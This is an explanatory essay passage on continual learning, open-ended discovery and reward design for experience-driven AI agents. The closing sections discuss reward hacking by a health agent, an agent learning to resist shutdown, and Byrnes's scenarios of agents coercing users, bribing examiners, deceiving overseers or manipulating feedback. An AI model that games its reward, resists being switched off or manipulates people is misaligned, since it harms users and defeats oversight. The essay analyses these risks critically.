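A unit that outputs 2 through outgoing weights of 0.5 and −0.1 contributes 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 to its score, while one that outputs 0.1 through the same weights contributes 0.06. A new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so at first it doesn't disturb what the network already does. Its score is therefore also zero, and the algorithm would replace it again at once if there were no minimum age for replacement. In the CIFAR-100 test, the minimum age was 1,000 updates and the replacement rate was 10⁻⁵, so a layer of 512 units replaced one unit about every 200 updates. Sutton described the idea to Sequoia Capital as generate and test, where the new units are proposals and ordinary backpropagation tests them.

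Continual backpropagation eliminated the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100 and did best on the ImageNet pairs. For the ant, the researchers added a small L2 penalty, which pulls every weight towards zero, and the agent kept improving on the unchanging floor for all 50 million steps.

The L2 penalty is a much simpler remedy and was often good enough. On the ImageNet pairs, it let an ordinary network keep improving over at least 5,000 tasks. Shrink and Perturb, which combines the penalty with small random changes to the weights, also worked. Both methods need careful tuning. In the ant experiment, a penalty strong enough to prevent the collapse also kept the agent from finding better ways to walk.

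Another simple remedy is to start again with a new network. On the ImageNet pairs, a new network would have been almost as accurate as one that used continual backpropagation, but slower to train. On the 5,000th pair, the network using continual backpropagation reached its best accuracy after ten passes through the images, compared with about 125 for a new network. Starting again may be acceptable for a small image classifier, but for a large language model it can cost millions of dollars, and an agent that stores no data would have nothing to retrain on.

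Continual backpropagation doesn't solve forgetting, as its inventors acknowledge. It scores units only on the current data, so a unit that helps only with cats will score badly during a long run of bus images, and the algorithm may replace it. The inventors suggest a score that includes a unit's past usefulness, but leave this to later work.

### A separate step size for every weight

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". His first suggestion was to learn a separate step size for each weight, as his algorithm IDBD does. Most weights would then have tiny step sizes, so a new example would barely change them.

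IDBD dates from *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent* (Sutton, 1992) and applies to a linear predictor. If δ is the error (the true value minus the prediction) and x is the input to a weight w, the algorithm makes three changes in order:

β ← β + θδxh

α ← e^β

w ← w + αδx

Here α is the weight's step size, θ is a small constant, and h is a fading record of the weight's recent changes. The product δxh is therefore positive when a new correction moves the weight in the same direction as those changes.

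Suppose a hospital robot predicts how many minutes each delivery will take. It has learned to allow 2 minutes for each corridor and 3 for the lift, so it predicts 8 + 3 = 11 minutes for a trip along four corridors with one lift ride. The lift has become slow, and the trip takes 16 minutes, an error of 5. With a step size of 0.05 for both weights, the corridor weight rises by 0.05 × 5 × 4 = 1, to 3, while the lift weight rises by only 0.05 × 5 × 1 = 0.25, to 3.25. The prediction for the same trip is now 15.25 minutes, much closer to 16, but the update has damaged a skill the robot already had. For four corridors and no lift, it now predicts 12 minutes instead of the correct 8.

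With IDBD, each weight would have its own step size, based on its past corrections. Corrections to the corridor weight have cancelled out, so its step size has shrunk to, say, 0.0001 and its h is about 0. The lift weight has a step size of 0.45, and its recent corrections have been upwards, with h = 2. If θ is 0.01, its β rises by 0.01 × 5 × 1 × 2 = 0.1, which raises its step size to about 0.5. The lift weight then rises by 2.5, to 5.5, while the corridor weight rises by 0.0001 × 5 × 4 = 0.002. The prediction for four corridors and no lift is now 8.008 minutes, so the old skill is almost unaffected.

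This protection also delays learning when the corridors themselves become slower. If every four-corridor trip took 5 minutes longer than predicted, the robot would need roughly 100 such trips before the corridor weight's step size grew enough to correct the error.

Degris and colleagues tested IDBD on a problem with two inputs. The right weight was always 0 for one input and kept flipping between −1 and 1 for the other. The best step sizes were 0 and about 0.33, and IDBD moved consistently towards them. RMSProp, a common method closely related to Adam, changed both step sizes together and sometimes ended further from the best values than it started.

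But IDBD needs tuning too. When the researchers made the flipping weights in a larger version of the problem ten times smaller or larger, the best value of θ shifted by five orders of magnitude. Later algorithms address some of IDBD's limits. SMD extends the idea to networks with several layers, Autostep reduces the need for tuning, and other versions work with temporal-difference learning. *MetaOptimize* (2024) describes a general framework that includes IDBD as a special case. Even so, Degris and colleagues, who include Sutton and Javed, wrote in 2024 that practical step-size learning for continual learning in deep networks was "still an open research question". It is much less obvious which weights should stay still in a deep network, where many weights share each skill, than in the robot's predictor, where each weight has one clear function.

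### Learning from each observation once

Most deep RL agents store past experience, often up to a million steps, and train on batches drawn from the store. An agent that follows Sutton's plan would instead learn from each observation as it arrives. In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024) tested three standard algorithms on 58 Atari games and 50 simulated control tasks, letting each store only its latest step. Even with the best of 30 settings for each task, typical performance was close to random play. Giving the algorithms small stores of experience didn't help much.

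Their remedy, Stream-X, has three parts. It rescales observations and rewards to a standard range. It applies layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each layer, and starts the network with few connections. It also limits every update. For each weight, it keeps a slowly fading record v of the largest recent correction, and divides each new correction u by v:

v ← max(βv, |u|)

w ← w + αu/v

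Here α is a fixed step size, and β is a number slightly below 1 that makes the record fade. If a weight's corrections are usually about 1 and a correction of 100 arrives, ordinary training would move the weight 100 times as far as usual. With these formulas, u/v can't exceed 1, so the weight never moves by more than α. There is no batch to average over, so without this limit one strange event could do a lot of damage.

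With a single setting for each algorithm, Stream-X often matched the methods that store experience. In another version of the ant task, the floor switched between high and low friction every 2 million steps. Each time a type of floor returned, the Stream-X agent ended up doing at least as well as it had the time before. SAC, a standard algorithm that here stored a million steps, collapsed after the first switch and didn't recover. The researchers can't say how much of the difference came from learning without a store and how much from the other parts of their method. They also can't tell whether the agent remembered each floor or relearned it.

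Another agent learned the video game Pong on a microcontroller with 512 kilobytes of memory. It won about 45% of its games at first and about 97% after 500,000 steps. A real ant-like robot learned to turn towards a set direction over about 11 hours in a busy laboratory, as people moved around and the daylight changed. But the robot used a pretrained vision network with fixed weights to process its camera images, so it did not learn entirely from its own experience.

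Dohare and colleagues found that normalisation made the loss of plasticity worse, while Elsayed and colleagues found it essential in some tasks. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two teams used different kinds of normalisation. Dohare and colleagues tested a variant of batch normalisation, which relies on averages over many examples, while Elsayed and colleagues used layer normalisation, which uses only the current example.

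### What happens in language models

Loss of plasticity may matter little for language models as developers build them now, since they go through only pretraining and a few later stages. Dohare and colleagues expect their remedy to bring only small gains with so few stages, and earlier training helped the CIFAR-100 network up to 40 classes. But an agent that updated its weights every night would go through 365 rounds of training in a year.

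*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) tests this with GPT-style models of 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. The researchers kept training the models on text and periodically measured how efficiently each could learn Vietnamese, which was not in the training sequence. They found evidence of plasticity loss across this range of sizes, with smaller models showing it earlier. It also occurred when the mix of languages stayed the same, much as the ant's agent failed on an unchanging floor. Greater size seems to delay the loss, so it might come too late to matter in the biggest models. The largest model tested was only about a hundredth the size of Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight version.

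The simpler remedies partly carry over to language models. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) argues for weight decay, which is closely related to the L2 penalty. Resets are less promising. In *FIRE* (2026), researchers pretrained a language model on one body of text and then continued on another. Resetting all the weights between the two stages gave poor results because the model lost more by forgetting the first text than it gained in plasticity. A partial method that tries to restore plasticity while keeping old knowledge worked better, even when the first stage was unusually long.

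The most direct remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old training data with the new. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting. Replay works better if the developer penalises the model for changing its predictions on the old text, rather than training it on that text again. Small step sizes also reduce forgetting, but they make training much longer, and replay lets developers use large ones. A language model can write its own replay data, because it can generate text similar to what it learned from. Replay conflicts with the ideal of learning from each moment once, but this may not matter to a company with plenty of storage.

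Another option is a low-rank update, in which the developer freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an addition of rank 8 has about 65,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. The developer can recover the old model by removing the addition, but the addition has less capacity for new skills than the full table.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

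Language models seem to forget less when they learn from reward than when they learn by imitation, which is the result in these experiments that most favors Sutton's side. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared RL with supervised fine-tuning in language models and robot models. When the two methods did about equally well on the new task, RL preserved far more of the old abilities. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's probabilities on the new task had moved from those of the original model, measured by KL divergence.

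Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers might move a model further than RL does, because the model also learns to imitate the style of those answers. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in a plain style 30% of the time, correctly in a formal style 1% of the time, and wrongly the other 69%. If all the worked examples are formal, supervised fine-tuning pushes the formal answer towards 100%, a KL divergence from the original model of ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6. RL rewards both styles, so the model can reach 100% accuracy by dropping the wrong answers and keeping the plain and formal ones in their old proportions, a divergence of only ln(1/0.31), or about 1.2.

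*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves a version of this for a very simple model that outputs a single token. Correct examples can still cause forgetting if the model also learns each task's particular style, and RL avoids this under idealised conditions. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than RL across several tasks and models, and attributes RL's advantage to the model learning from its own current answers.

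This evidence favours learning from experience, but it also supports starting from pretraining, since RL here preserves what the model learned from text. RL's advantage may also shrink when a task requires behaviour the model rarely produces. If one in a million of the original model's attempts were right, making it always right would require a divergence of at least about 13.8. The evidence also comes from limited rounds of fine-tuning. The agent controlling the ant also learned by RL, and over tens of millions of steps it forgot how to walk and lost the ability to relearn.

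### How large the demonstrations are

The largest network in which Dohare and colleagues tested continual backpropagation on CIFAR-100 was an 18-layer residual network with about 11 million weights. Stream-X has worked only in simple networks, and Degris and colleagues demonstrated IDBD on problems with at most 20 inputs. The largest network in which any of these tests measured loss of plasticity was the 314-million-weight language model, but that work did not test Sutton's remedy. Oak Lab aims for a trillion weights, about 90,000 times as many as the residual network has.

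If Javed is right that curing forgetting requires a new model, testing the cure at full size will be expensive, but a language model with 300 million weights is cheap to train by current standards. Researchers could train two, one with learned step sizes and continual backpropagation, and the other with ordinary methods, weight decay and replay. They could then train both on a hundred languages in turn, and test how well each still handled the first language and how quickly it learned the last. If the first model did as well as the second on both tests without storing or replaying any old text, Sutton would have much better grounds for calling forgetting curable.

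## Open-ended discovery and the part played by foundation models

Even a network that never lost its ability to learn would need new things to learn. AlphaZero played against itself, so its opponent was always as strong as it was, but most fields don't supply problems that get harder as the learner improves, and people have written down a limited number of them. Researchers in open-endedness look for systems that keep producing new problems and solutions. Much of their work now relies on foundation models, which are large models, such as language models, pretrained on broad human data and used for many purposes.

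### What counts as open-ended

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended for a particular observer if what it produces is both novel and learnable. The observer has seen everything the system produced up to time t and tries to predict what it will produce at a later time T. If ℓ(t, T) is the expected error of that prediction, the two conditions are:

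Novel: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)

Learnable: for every t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T)

The first condition means that something even harder to predict will always come later, and the second means that seeing more of the history always helps.

Television static fails the first condition. Suppose each pixel is black or white with equal probability. A viewer soon learns these probabilities, and after that every frame is equally hard to predict. If somebody keeps switching to a random, unrelated channel, the viewer may keep being surprised, but the earlier channels don't help to predict the next one, so the second condition fails.

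AlphaGo and AlphaZero count as open-ended, at least for strong human players. Each new version in training plays moves that an expert would have thought unlikely. The expert can study those moves and improve, and then a later version wins with something else. An average player can no longer learn from AlphaZero once its style becomes too strange, and an observer who already knew perfect play would never find it novel. A system can also be open-ended without exploring its whole field. Researchers have beaten copies of AlphaZero with strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn.

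Hughes and colleagues mention evolution only in passing, but it seems to fit their definition. Someone who had seen only single-celled life would predict a giraffe poorly, and would do better after seeing the early mammals, because each species is a modified version of an earlier one. The formula may be too strict in requiring that more history always help, since a history that ended just before a mass extinction could mislead. They also suggest a weaker version, in which more history only has to be very likely to help, and this suits evolution better.

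By this definition, a language model trained on a fixed body of text is not open-ended, because an observer who could model that text would eventually stop being surprised. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that retraining on new data, or combining ideas in context with an outside check on the results, could change this. They call open-endedness "fundamentally an experiential process", which is close to what Silver and Sutton wrote a year later. But they also think that foundation models provide what was missing for open-endedness across many fields, so they accept something like the data claim and reject the starting-point claim.

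Under this definition, the observer's measure of error determines which features count, so someone still has to decide which discoveries are worth making.

### Courses and walkers that develop together

An older approach lets problems and solutions develop side by side. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, used a simulated two-legged walker crossing an obstacle course. POET starts with flat ground and a walker controlled by a network with random weights. When a walker does well on its course, POET makes altered copies of the course, perhaps with wider gaps or higher stumps. It discards a copy if a walker scores below 50 on it, which suggests the course is too hard, or above 300, which suggests it is too easy. It favours the most unusual of the remaining copies. Each walker trains on its own course, and POET regularly tests the other walkers on that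 course, replacing the current one if another does better.

Walkers trained directly on the hardest courses that POET solved could not solve them. A score of 230 counted as success, and on three such courses the best of five direct attempts scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. Walkers lost 100 points for falling, so these ones learned to stand still in front of an obstacle. A curriculum that made the obstacles harder step by step until they matched the target course also failed on the harder courses, even with as much computation as POET had used.

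The exchanges between courses explain much of the difference. One walker had learned to shuffle along flat ground on its knees. POET copied it to a course with stumps, where it had to learn to stand up and jump, and later moved the standing walker back to the flat course. After further training, the standing walker scored 349 on flat ground, while the kneeling one scored 309 with the same amount of training. When Wang and colleagues switched off these exchanges, POET solved none of the courses in the most difficult class.

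POET learned without human examples and generated its own problems, so it is good evidence for the experience-first side. But its designers described every course by a few numbers, such as gap width and roughness. Hughes and colleagues expect it to stop producing anything new once its walkers can cross every terrain that can be described this way. They report a similar limit for AdA, a DeepMind agent trained in a 3D world with 25 billion possible tasks. Novelty began to level off after about a month of training.

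A simulated kitchen where almost any instruction could be a task would offer a richer set of tasks, but a new agent would find most of them impossible and some trivial. Many of the tasks it could learn would be dull, such as laying out the cutlery in one more slightly different pattern. POET's score limits can remove the impossible and trivial tasks but not the dull ones.

### Asking a language model what is interesting

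*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) proposed leaving that judgement to a language model. People write about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on their text may have learned their taste. OMNI first measures learning progress, which is how much the agent's success rate on each task has recently changed. Tasks where the rate is changing quickly get more weight in training. A language model then receives a list of what the agent can already do and picks out the remaining tasks that people would find interesting. OMNI multiplies the weights of all the other tasks by 0.001.

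Suppose the weights based on learning progress are 0.4 for making a pickaxe and 0.6 for collecting a seventh piece of wood. If the language model classifies the second task as boring, its weight falls to 0.0006. The agent then tries to collect the wood in about 15 of every 10,000 attempts instead of 6,000.

The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The researchers chose 15 interesting tasks, then added 90 boring ones and 1,023 impossible ones. Each boring task consisted of repeating an interesting task two to ten times. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

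| How the agent's tasks were chosen | Tasks learned, out of 105 | Interesting tasks learned, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and GPT-3's judgement | 82 | 14 |

GPT-3's judgement clearly helped, but learning progress, which uses no human text, accounts for more of the improvement. The test was also easy, because the researchers had defined "boring" mostly as "the same task with a different number", which a short hand-written rule could have caught. GPT-3 did about as well as an ideal judge that they built for comparison, which shows that it recognised the researchers' categories but not whether it would recognise an unfamiliar task that later turned out to matter.

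In a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 invented the tasks and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had completed them. The agent learned more tasks this way than when a program generated them at random, but most of the random tasks were too hard for it, so GPT-4 may have helped mainly by suggesting feasible ones. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a language model writes the code for a new environment, then makes a second check by comparing the task with the most similar ones in an archive to see whether it is new.

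### Voyager and AlphaEvolve

Voyager, a 2023 agent for Minecraft, combined several of these ideas. Hughes and colleagues describe how a language model sets the agent's next task, revises its attempts after seeing the results, and stores each working skill in a library for later use. The model's weights never change. Unlike the Minecraft agents that learned from scratch, Voyager could draw on whatever the model's training text contained about the game.

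DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, searches for better computer programs. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple first program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any proposed solution. One of its test problems is to fit 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describe the loop:

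1. AlphaEvolve takes some of the better programs from its database and puts them in a prompt.
2. A language model suggests changes to the code, such as arranging the circles in rings instead of rows.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores the result.
4. The best working programs go into the database. To preserve variety, AlphaEvolve may also keep the best program of each type, for instance the best short one and the best long one.

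The language model makes changes that are worth testing. A random change to one character of a program will usually stop it from running, whereas a model trained on human code can rewrite a whole method and produce something that works. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that AlphaEvolve does this without training the model on the problem, so its discoveries are stored only in the programs, not in the model's weights.

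Comparing similar systems that use different models gives some idea of how much the model matters. AlphaEvolve's total for the 26 circles was 2.63586. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, reached 2.63598 with a fairly small open model. But in fitting 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger one, that model only reached a size of 4.028, while Google's stronger Gemini 2.5 models reached 3.938 in the same system and AlphaEvolve reached 3.930. In one circle problem, a naive version of the search matched the full method but needed more than twice as many evaluations. So a modest model with a reliable evaluator is enough for some problems, but the quality of the model's suggestions limits the results on others.

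*Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) tests the contribution of human knowledge more directly. Its system, DeepEvolve, started from an algorithm for predicting the properties of molecules, which scored 0.791. Trial and selection raised the score to 0.797 when the system used only the language model's existing knowledge, and to 0.815 when it could also search the research literature. In this case, adding more human text improved the score more than trial and selection had without it.

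A high score also doesn't show that a system has found a new idea. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. The most common change was to adjust a number in an existing method, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to help. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the programming-contest problems, so better scores on the public tests didn't carry over to the hidden ones. AlphaEvolve can also bury a good idea in needless complications, a related fault that *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) deals with. The researchers remove parts of the algorithms AlphaEvolve finds and test what is left on games the search never used.

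AlphaEvolve produces variations and selects among them by itself, as Sutton wants an agent to do, but people still have to decide what makes one variation better than another. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions.

### A coding agent that rewrites itself

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will be an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. (Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune worked on both this project and OMNI.)

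The machine starts with one coding agent, made up of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with fixed weights and a small program that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, the machine picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines records of its attempts at a set of programming tasks, proposes one improvement and writes it into its own code. The machine then tests the new agent on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if it passes and another 140 if it is among the best. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

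After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The machine's changes to itself included, for example, more precise editing tools and a method of making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. The final scores were about the same as those of good open-source agents designed by people, so the machine automated familiar kinds of improvement more than it discovered anything beyond human knowledge.

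The researchers removed two parts of the method, one at a time. When the original agent made all the changes, so that later agents couldn't use their improvements to make further ones, progress soon slowed. When the machine kept only its latest version instead of an archive, one bad change made every later improvement harder. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, so a search that always built on the top scorer might have dropped them.

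The size of the improvement depended on which pretrained language model ran the code. With the original code, o3-mini solved 23% of the SWE-bench tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 20% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 19%. With the best code the machine had found, they solved 33%, 50% and 59.5%. The improvements therefore carried over to models that took no part in the search, but o3-mini gained 10 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 40. No version ran without a pretrained model, and a network with random weights could not have written the first change. Zhang and colleagues expect the underlying model to limit what the machine can achieve, and suggest that a later version could rewrite its own training program.

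The rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive also stayed fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a 2026 successor called Hyperagents can edit its own self-modification procedure. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) proposes training models to find and formulate problems as well as solve them. It describes a drug-discovery system, GALILEO, that revises its hypotheses after experiments by robots and people in a real laboratory. Such experiments can contradict everything in the model's training text more easily than a simulation score can.

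### Generated worlds as a source of experience

Laboratory experiments are slow, so some researchers want models to generate the worlds agents practise in. DeepMind's Genie models learn from video to produce environments that respond to a player's actions. The first version, from 2024, made simple scenes like those in platform games. Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a three-dimensional scene that a user can explore in real time for a few minutes. Hughes and colleagues suggest that such models, together with learned models of reward, could give an agent an endless curriculum of realistic tasks.

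This would remove POET's limitation, since nobody would have to list the possible obstacles in advance. But an agent in a generated world learns the consequences that the model predicts, and the model learned them from recordings. If the training videos include thousands of people pouring water but none of a particular acid touching a particular metal, the model's prediction of what happens to the metal will be a guess, and the agent will learn that guess. The changing inventories in Dreamer 4's Minecraft world were a milder form of this problem.

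Practice in a world simulated by a model that imitates video is only partly experience in Sutton's sense, because the model produces the result of each action. Such practice could be very useful for learning skills like walking through a crowded room, for which there are many recordings, but it is poorly suited to discovering facts about the physical world that nobody has filmed.

### Borrowed taste and curiosity

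Voyager, AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine all learn from trials, and AlphaEvolve's best programs were not in anyone's training data. This supports the data claim. But the trials start from suggestions by a model that learned to imitate people, which counts against the starting-point claim. The three systems also accumulate discoveries in an archive or a skill library while the model's weights stay fixed, which Sutton's online-learning claim doesn't allow for in a generally intelligent agent.

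An advocate of learning from experience can reply that using human judgments of what is interesting to choose tasks restricts what a system will explore. Those judgments reflect what has been useful to people so far. If a language model shares them, OMNI will give a thousandth of the usual weight to tasks whose value nobody has noticed. This applies the ceiling claim to the questions a system pursues instead of the answers it finds. POET gives a small example of what might be lost, because a designer who wanted a better walk on flat ground would have had little reason to send the walker over stumps.

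How serious this is depends on how strictly the system excludes options it rates poorly. OMNI gives boring tasks less weight, but never zero, and the Darwin Gödel Machine gives every agent in its archive some chance of becoming a parent. Neither experiment measured how many valuable tasks or changes the language model passed over.

The main alternative is to reward curiosity. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) traces this idea to Schmidhuber's 1990 work. In the simplest version, the agent predicts what it will observe next and receives a reward equal to its prediction error, so it seeks out what it can't yet predict. Computing this reward doesn't require human text or a judge.

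An agent rewarded for its prediction error can keep earning rewards by watching television static forever, because it can never predict the next frame. A better version rewards the agent for reducing its error. If its error on static was 1 bit per pixel yesterday and is 1 bit today, it has made no progress and gets nothing. But it can still earn a small reward for each new arrangement of the cutlery, since each takes a little learning. Measures of novelty have a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues note in the OMNI paper that an agent can satisfy them with solutions that look different but are all trivial.

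Curiosity can still be useful despite these failures. An extra reward for unfamiliar situations helped Agent57 succeed at Montezuma's Revenge, and learning progress alone took the Crafter agent from 4 tasks to 55. Both worked in small worlds, where an agent that tries everything it can learn will soon reach something useful. In a larger world, it can waste more time on things that are new and learnable but pointless. A language model's judgement of what is worthwhile helps most there, but the worthwhile things it overlooks would also be hardest to notice. Evolution needed neither human judgement nor a curiosity reward, but it has had more than a billion years and an enormous number of organisms.

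## Where rewards would come from, and what happens if they are wrong

Curiosity can keep an agent learning, but a company that sells a health agent also wants the agent to make users healthier. In reinforcement learning, the company has to express that aim as a reward. Silver and Sutton once argued that almost any reward could produce intelligence. But the choice of reward matters much more for whether an agent does what people want than for whether it becomes intelligent.

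### One reward, many abilities

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". In their example, a squirrel rewarded only for avoiding hunger must recognise good nuts, choose where to bury them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels about them. Nobody has to set separate goals for vision, memory and social skill, because the squirrel needs all three abilities to eat.

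A developer can write a reward for one particular behaviour, such as naming objects correctly. The much bolder hypothesis is that a simple reward will bring out general abilities if the world is complicated enough. Suppose an agent gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent tools or set up a pebble-collecting company.

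Silver and colleagues do not guarantee how quickly an agent would learn all this. Their evidence comes mostly from programs such as AlphaZero, which they admit worked in far narrower environments. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) accused them of collecting cases that fit the hypothesis without considering other explanations. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, objected that the idea largely repeats radical behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by reward and punishment. Silver and colleagues had noted that reinforcement learning differs from behaviourism because its agents can build up and use an internal state.

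Even if the hypothesis is right, the pebble collector might become extremely capable and still pursue nothing but pebbles.

### Whether one number is enough

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to making the reward a single number. Silver and colleagues had written that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but some good compromises between them do not score highest under any weights.

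Suppose a health agent scores three plans for fitness and enjoyment. A boot camp gets 10 and 0, an evening on the sofa gets 0 and 10, and a daily walk gets 4 and 4. If the agent adds the two scores with weight w on fitness and 1 − w on enjoyment, the walk always scores 4. The boot camp scores 10w and the sofa 10(1 − w), so one of them always scores at least 5. The agent will therefore never choose the walk, whatever the weights, even though many users would prefer it.

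A designer could avoid this problem by rewarding the lower of the two scores, which gives the walk 4 and the others 0. That reward is still a single number, so the example is a stronger argument against weighted sums than against single-number rewards. Vamplew and colleagues add that a single number can't express some preferences, such as a strict rule that no amount of enjoyment makes up for any loss of safety.

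Their practical argument is stronger. If an agent keeps separate estimates for fitness and enjoyment, it can change its plan as soon as the user's priorities change, and it can explain which trade-off it made. An agent that has seen only the total has to learn again when priorities change. An agent could also use the separate estimates to recognize when to ask for help. In one of their examples, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system should try to reach a responsible person and, if it can't, shut down safely.

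Vamplew and colleagues also compared the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent enslaves humanity and uses up every resource to make paperclips. They criticised *Reward is enough* for calling for general AI without suggesting a reward that would suit people. They conceded that their own approach doesn't guarantee control of a superhuman system, which might deceive its overseers.

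### A reward that adjusts to the user

In 2025, Silver and Sutton sketched a way to choose the reward. They pointed out that an agent could measure many things in the world, including profits, exam results, energy use and carbon dioxide levels. But an agent with one fixed measurement as its reward couldn't serve users with different goals. They therefore suggested that a neural network could calculate the reward, a single number, from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. The reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps for a user who wanted to get fitter, or on exam results for one who wanted to learn Spanish.

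The user's feedback would then adjust the network, in a process Silver and Sutton call bi-level optimisation. At the lower level, the agent learns to get more of the current reward. At the upper level, the network changes which measurements it uses and how it combines them, so that pursuing the reward satisfies the user more. Silver and Sutton hope a little human feedback could guide a great deal of independent learning.

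They give no formula for the fitness reward, but a simple one might be

reward = steps in thousands + hours of sleep − 0.5 × (resting heart rate − 60)

Suppose the user starts with 4,000 steps a day, 6 hours of sleep and a resting heart rate of 72. The reward is 4 + 6 − 6 = 4. After three months of good advice, the user takes 8,000 steps, sleeps for 7 hours and has a resting heart rate of 66, so the reward is 8 + 7 − 3 = 12.

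### Better numbers without better health

The agent can get a reward above 12 without making the user any fitter. Suppose the user's watch mistakes the arm movements of knitting for steps, and an evening of knitting adds 16,000 to the count. The reward is now 20 + 6 − 6 = 20. If the agent tries many suggestions and repeats those that raise the reward, it will end up recommending knitting, even without intending to deceive anyone. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming.

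User feedback would probably correct this error. The user sees 20,000 steps recorded after a day in an armchair and complains, and the network cuts the weight on steps from 1 to 0.2. Knitting now scores 4 + 6 − 6 = 4, while the good advice scores 1.6 + 7 − 3 = 5.6.

But beta blockers, which are common heart drugs, also lower the resting heart rate without making anyone fitter. If the agent persuades the user to get a prescription and the rate falls to 60, the reward is 0.8 + 6 − 0 = 6.8, even though the user hasn't exercised or slept more. The user sees a better number and may have no reason to complain. The user's feedback also comes too late if a running plan slowly damages their knees, and it is misleading if the agent has learned to keep them happy with praise.

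A yearly fitness test would probably expose the trick with the pills, and the network could include its result. But the agent would then have to wait a year to find out whether its advice had worked, so a developer would be tempted to use the watch instead.

### What Silver and Sutton expect

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that learning from experience increases some risks. An agent that pursues a goal by itself for months gives people fewer chances to intervene. Its reasoning may also be harder to interpret if the agent stops thinking in human terms.

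They also claim three safety benefits. One is that an experiential agent can adapt to broken hardware, a pandemic or signs that it is upsetting people, while a fixed system may carry on unchanged. This could help, but the same ability could also make an agent harder to control. An agent that loses reward whenever an engineer switches it off may learn to avoid being switched off.

People can also correct a bad reward by trial and error. If an agent starts making too many paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward before it uses up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton compare this to how people change the goals they set for each other when someone games those goals, and accept that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

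They also expect slow physical experiments, such as drug trials, to limit how fast AI can improve itself. That limit hardly applies to programming or mathematics, and slow results also delay the feedback meant to correct the reward.

### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes works on making reinforcement-learning agents pursue what their developers intend, a problem known as alignment. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future AI will be closer to MuZero than to a language model. But he expects their reward scheme to produce agents that are indifferent to people and cooperate only while doing so benefits them.

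He starts with the fitness example and assumes a far more capable agent. It could attach the step tracker to a paint shaker, drug the user to increase sleep, or force the user to exercise. An agent with five years to teach someone Spanish could steal money for tutors or bribe whoever runs the exam.

Making feedback part of the reward gives the agent another thing to manipulate. Silver suggested on a DeepMind podcast that a system able to understand people's distress signals would adapt as soon as its making paperclips began to upset them, though he said he didn't claim to have the answers. Byrnes replies that the agent could also get fewer distress signals by forcing people to hide their distress or changing the people themselves. It could also force the user to press the button for good feedback.

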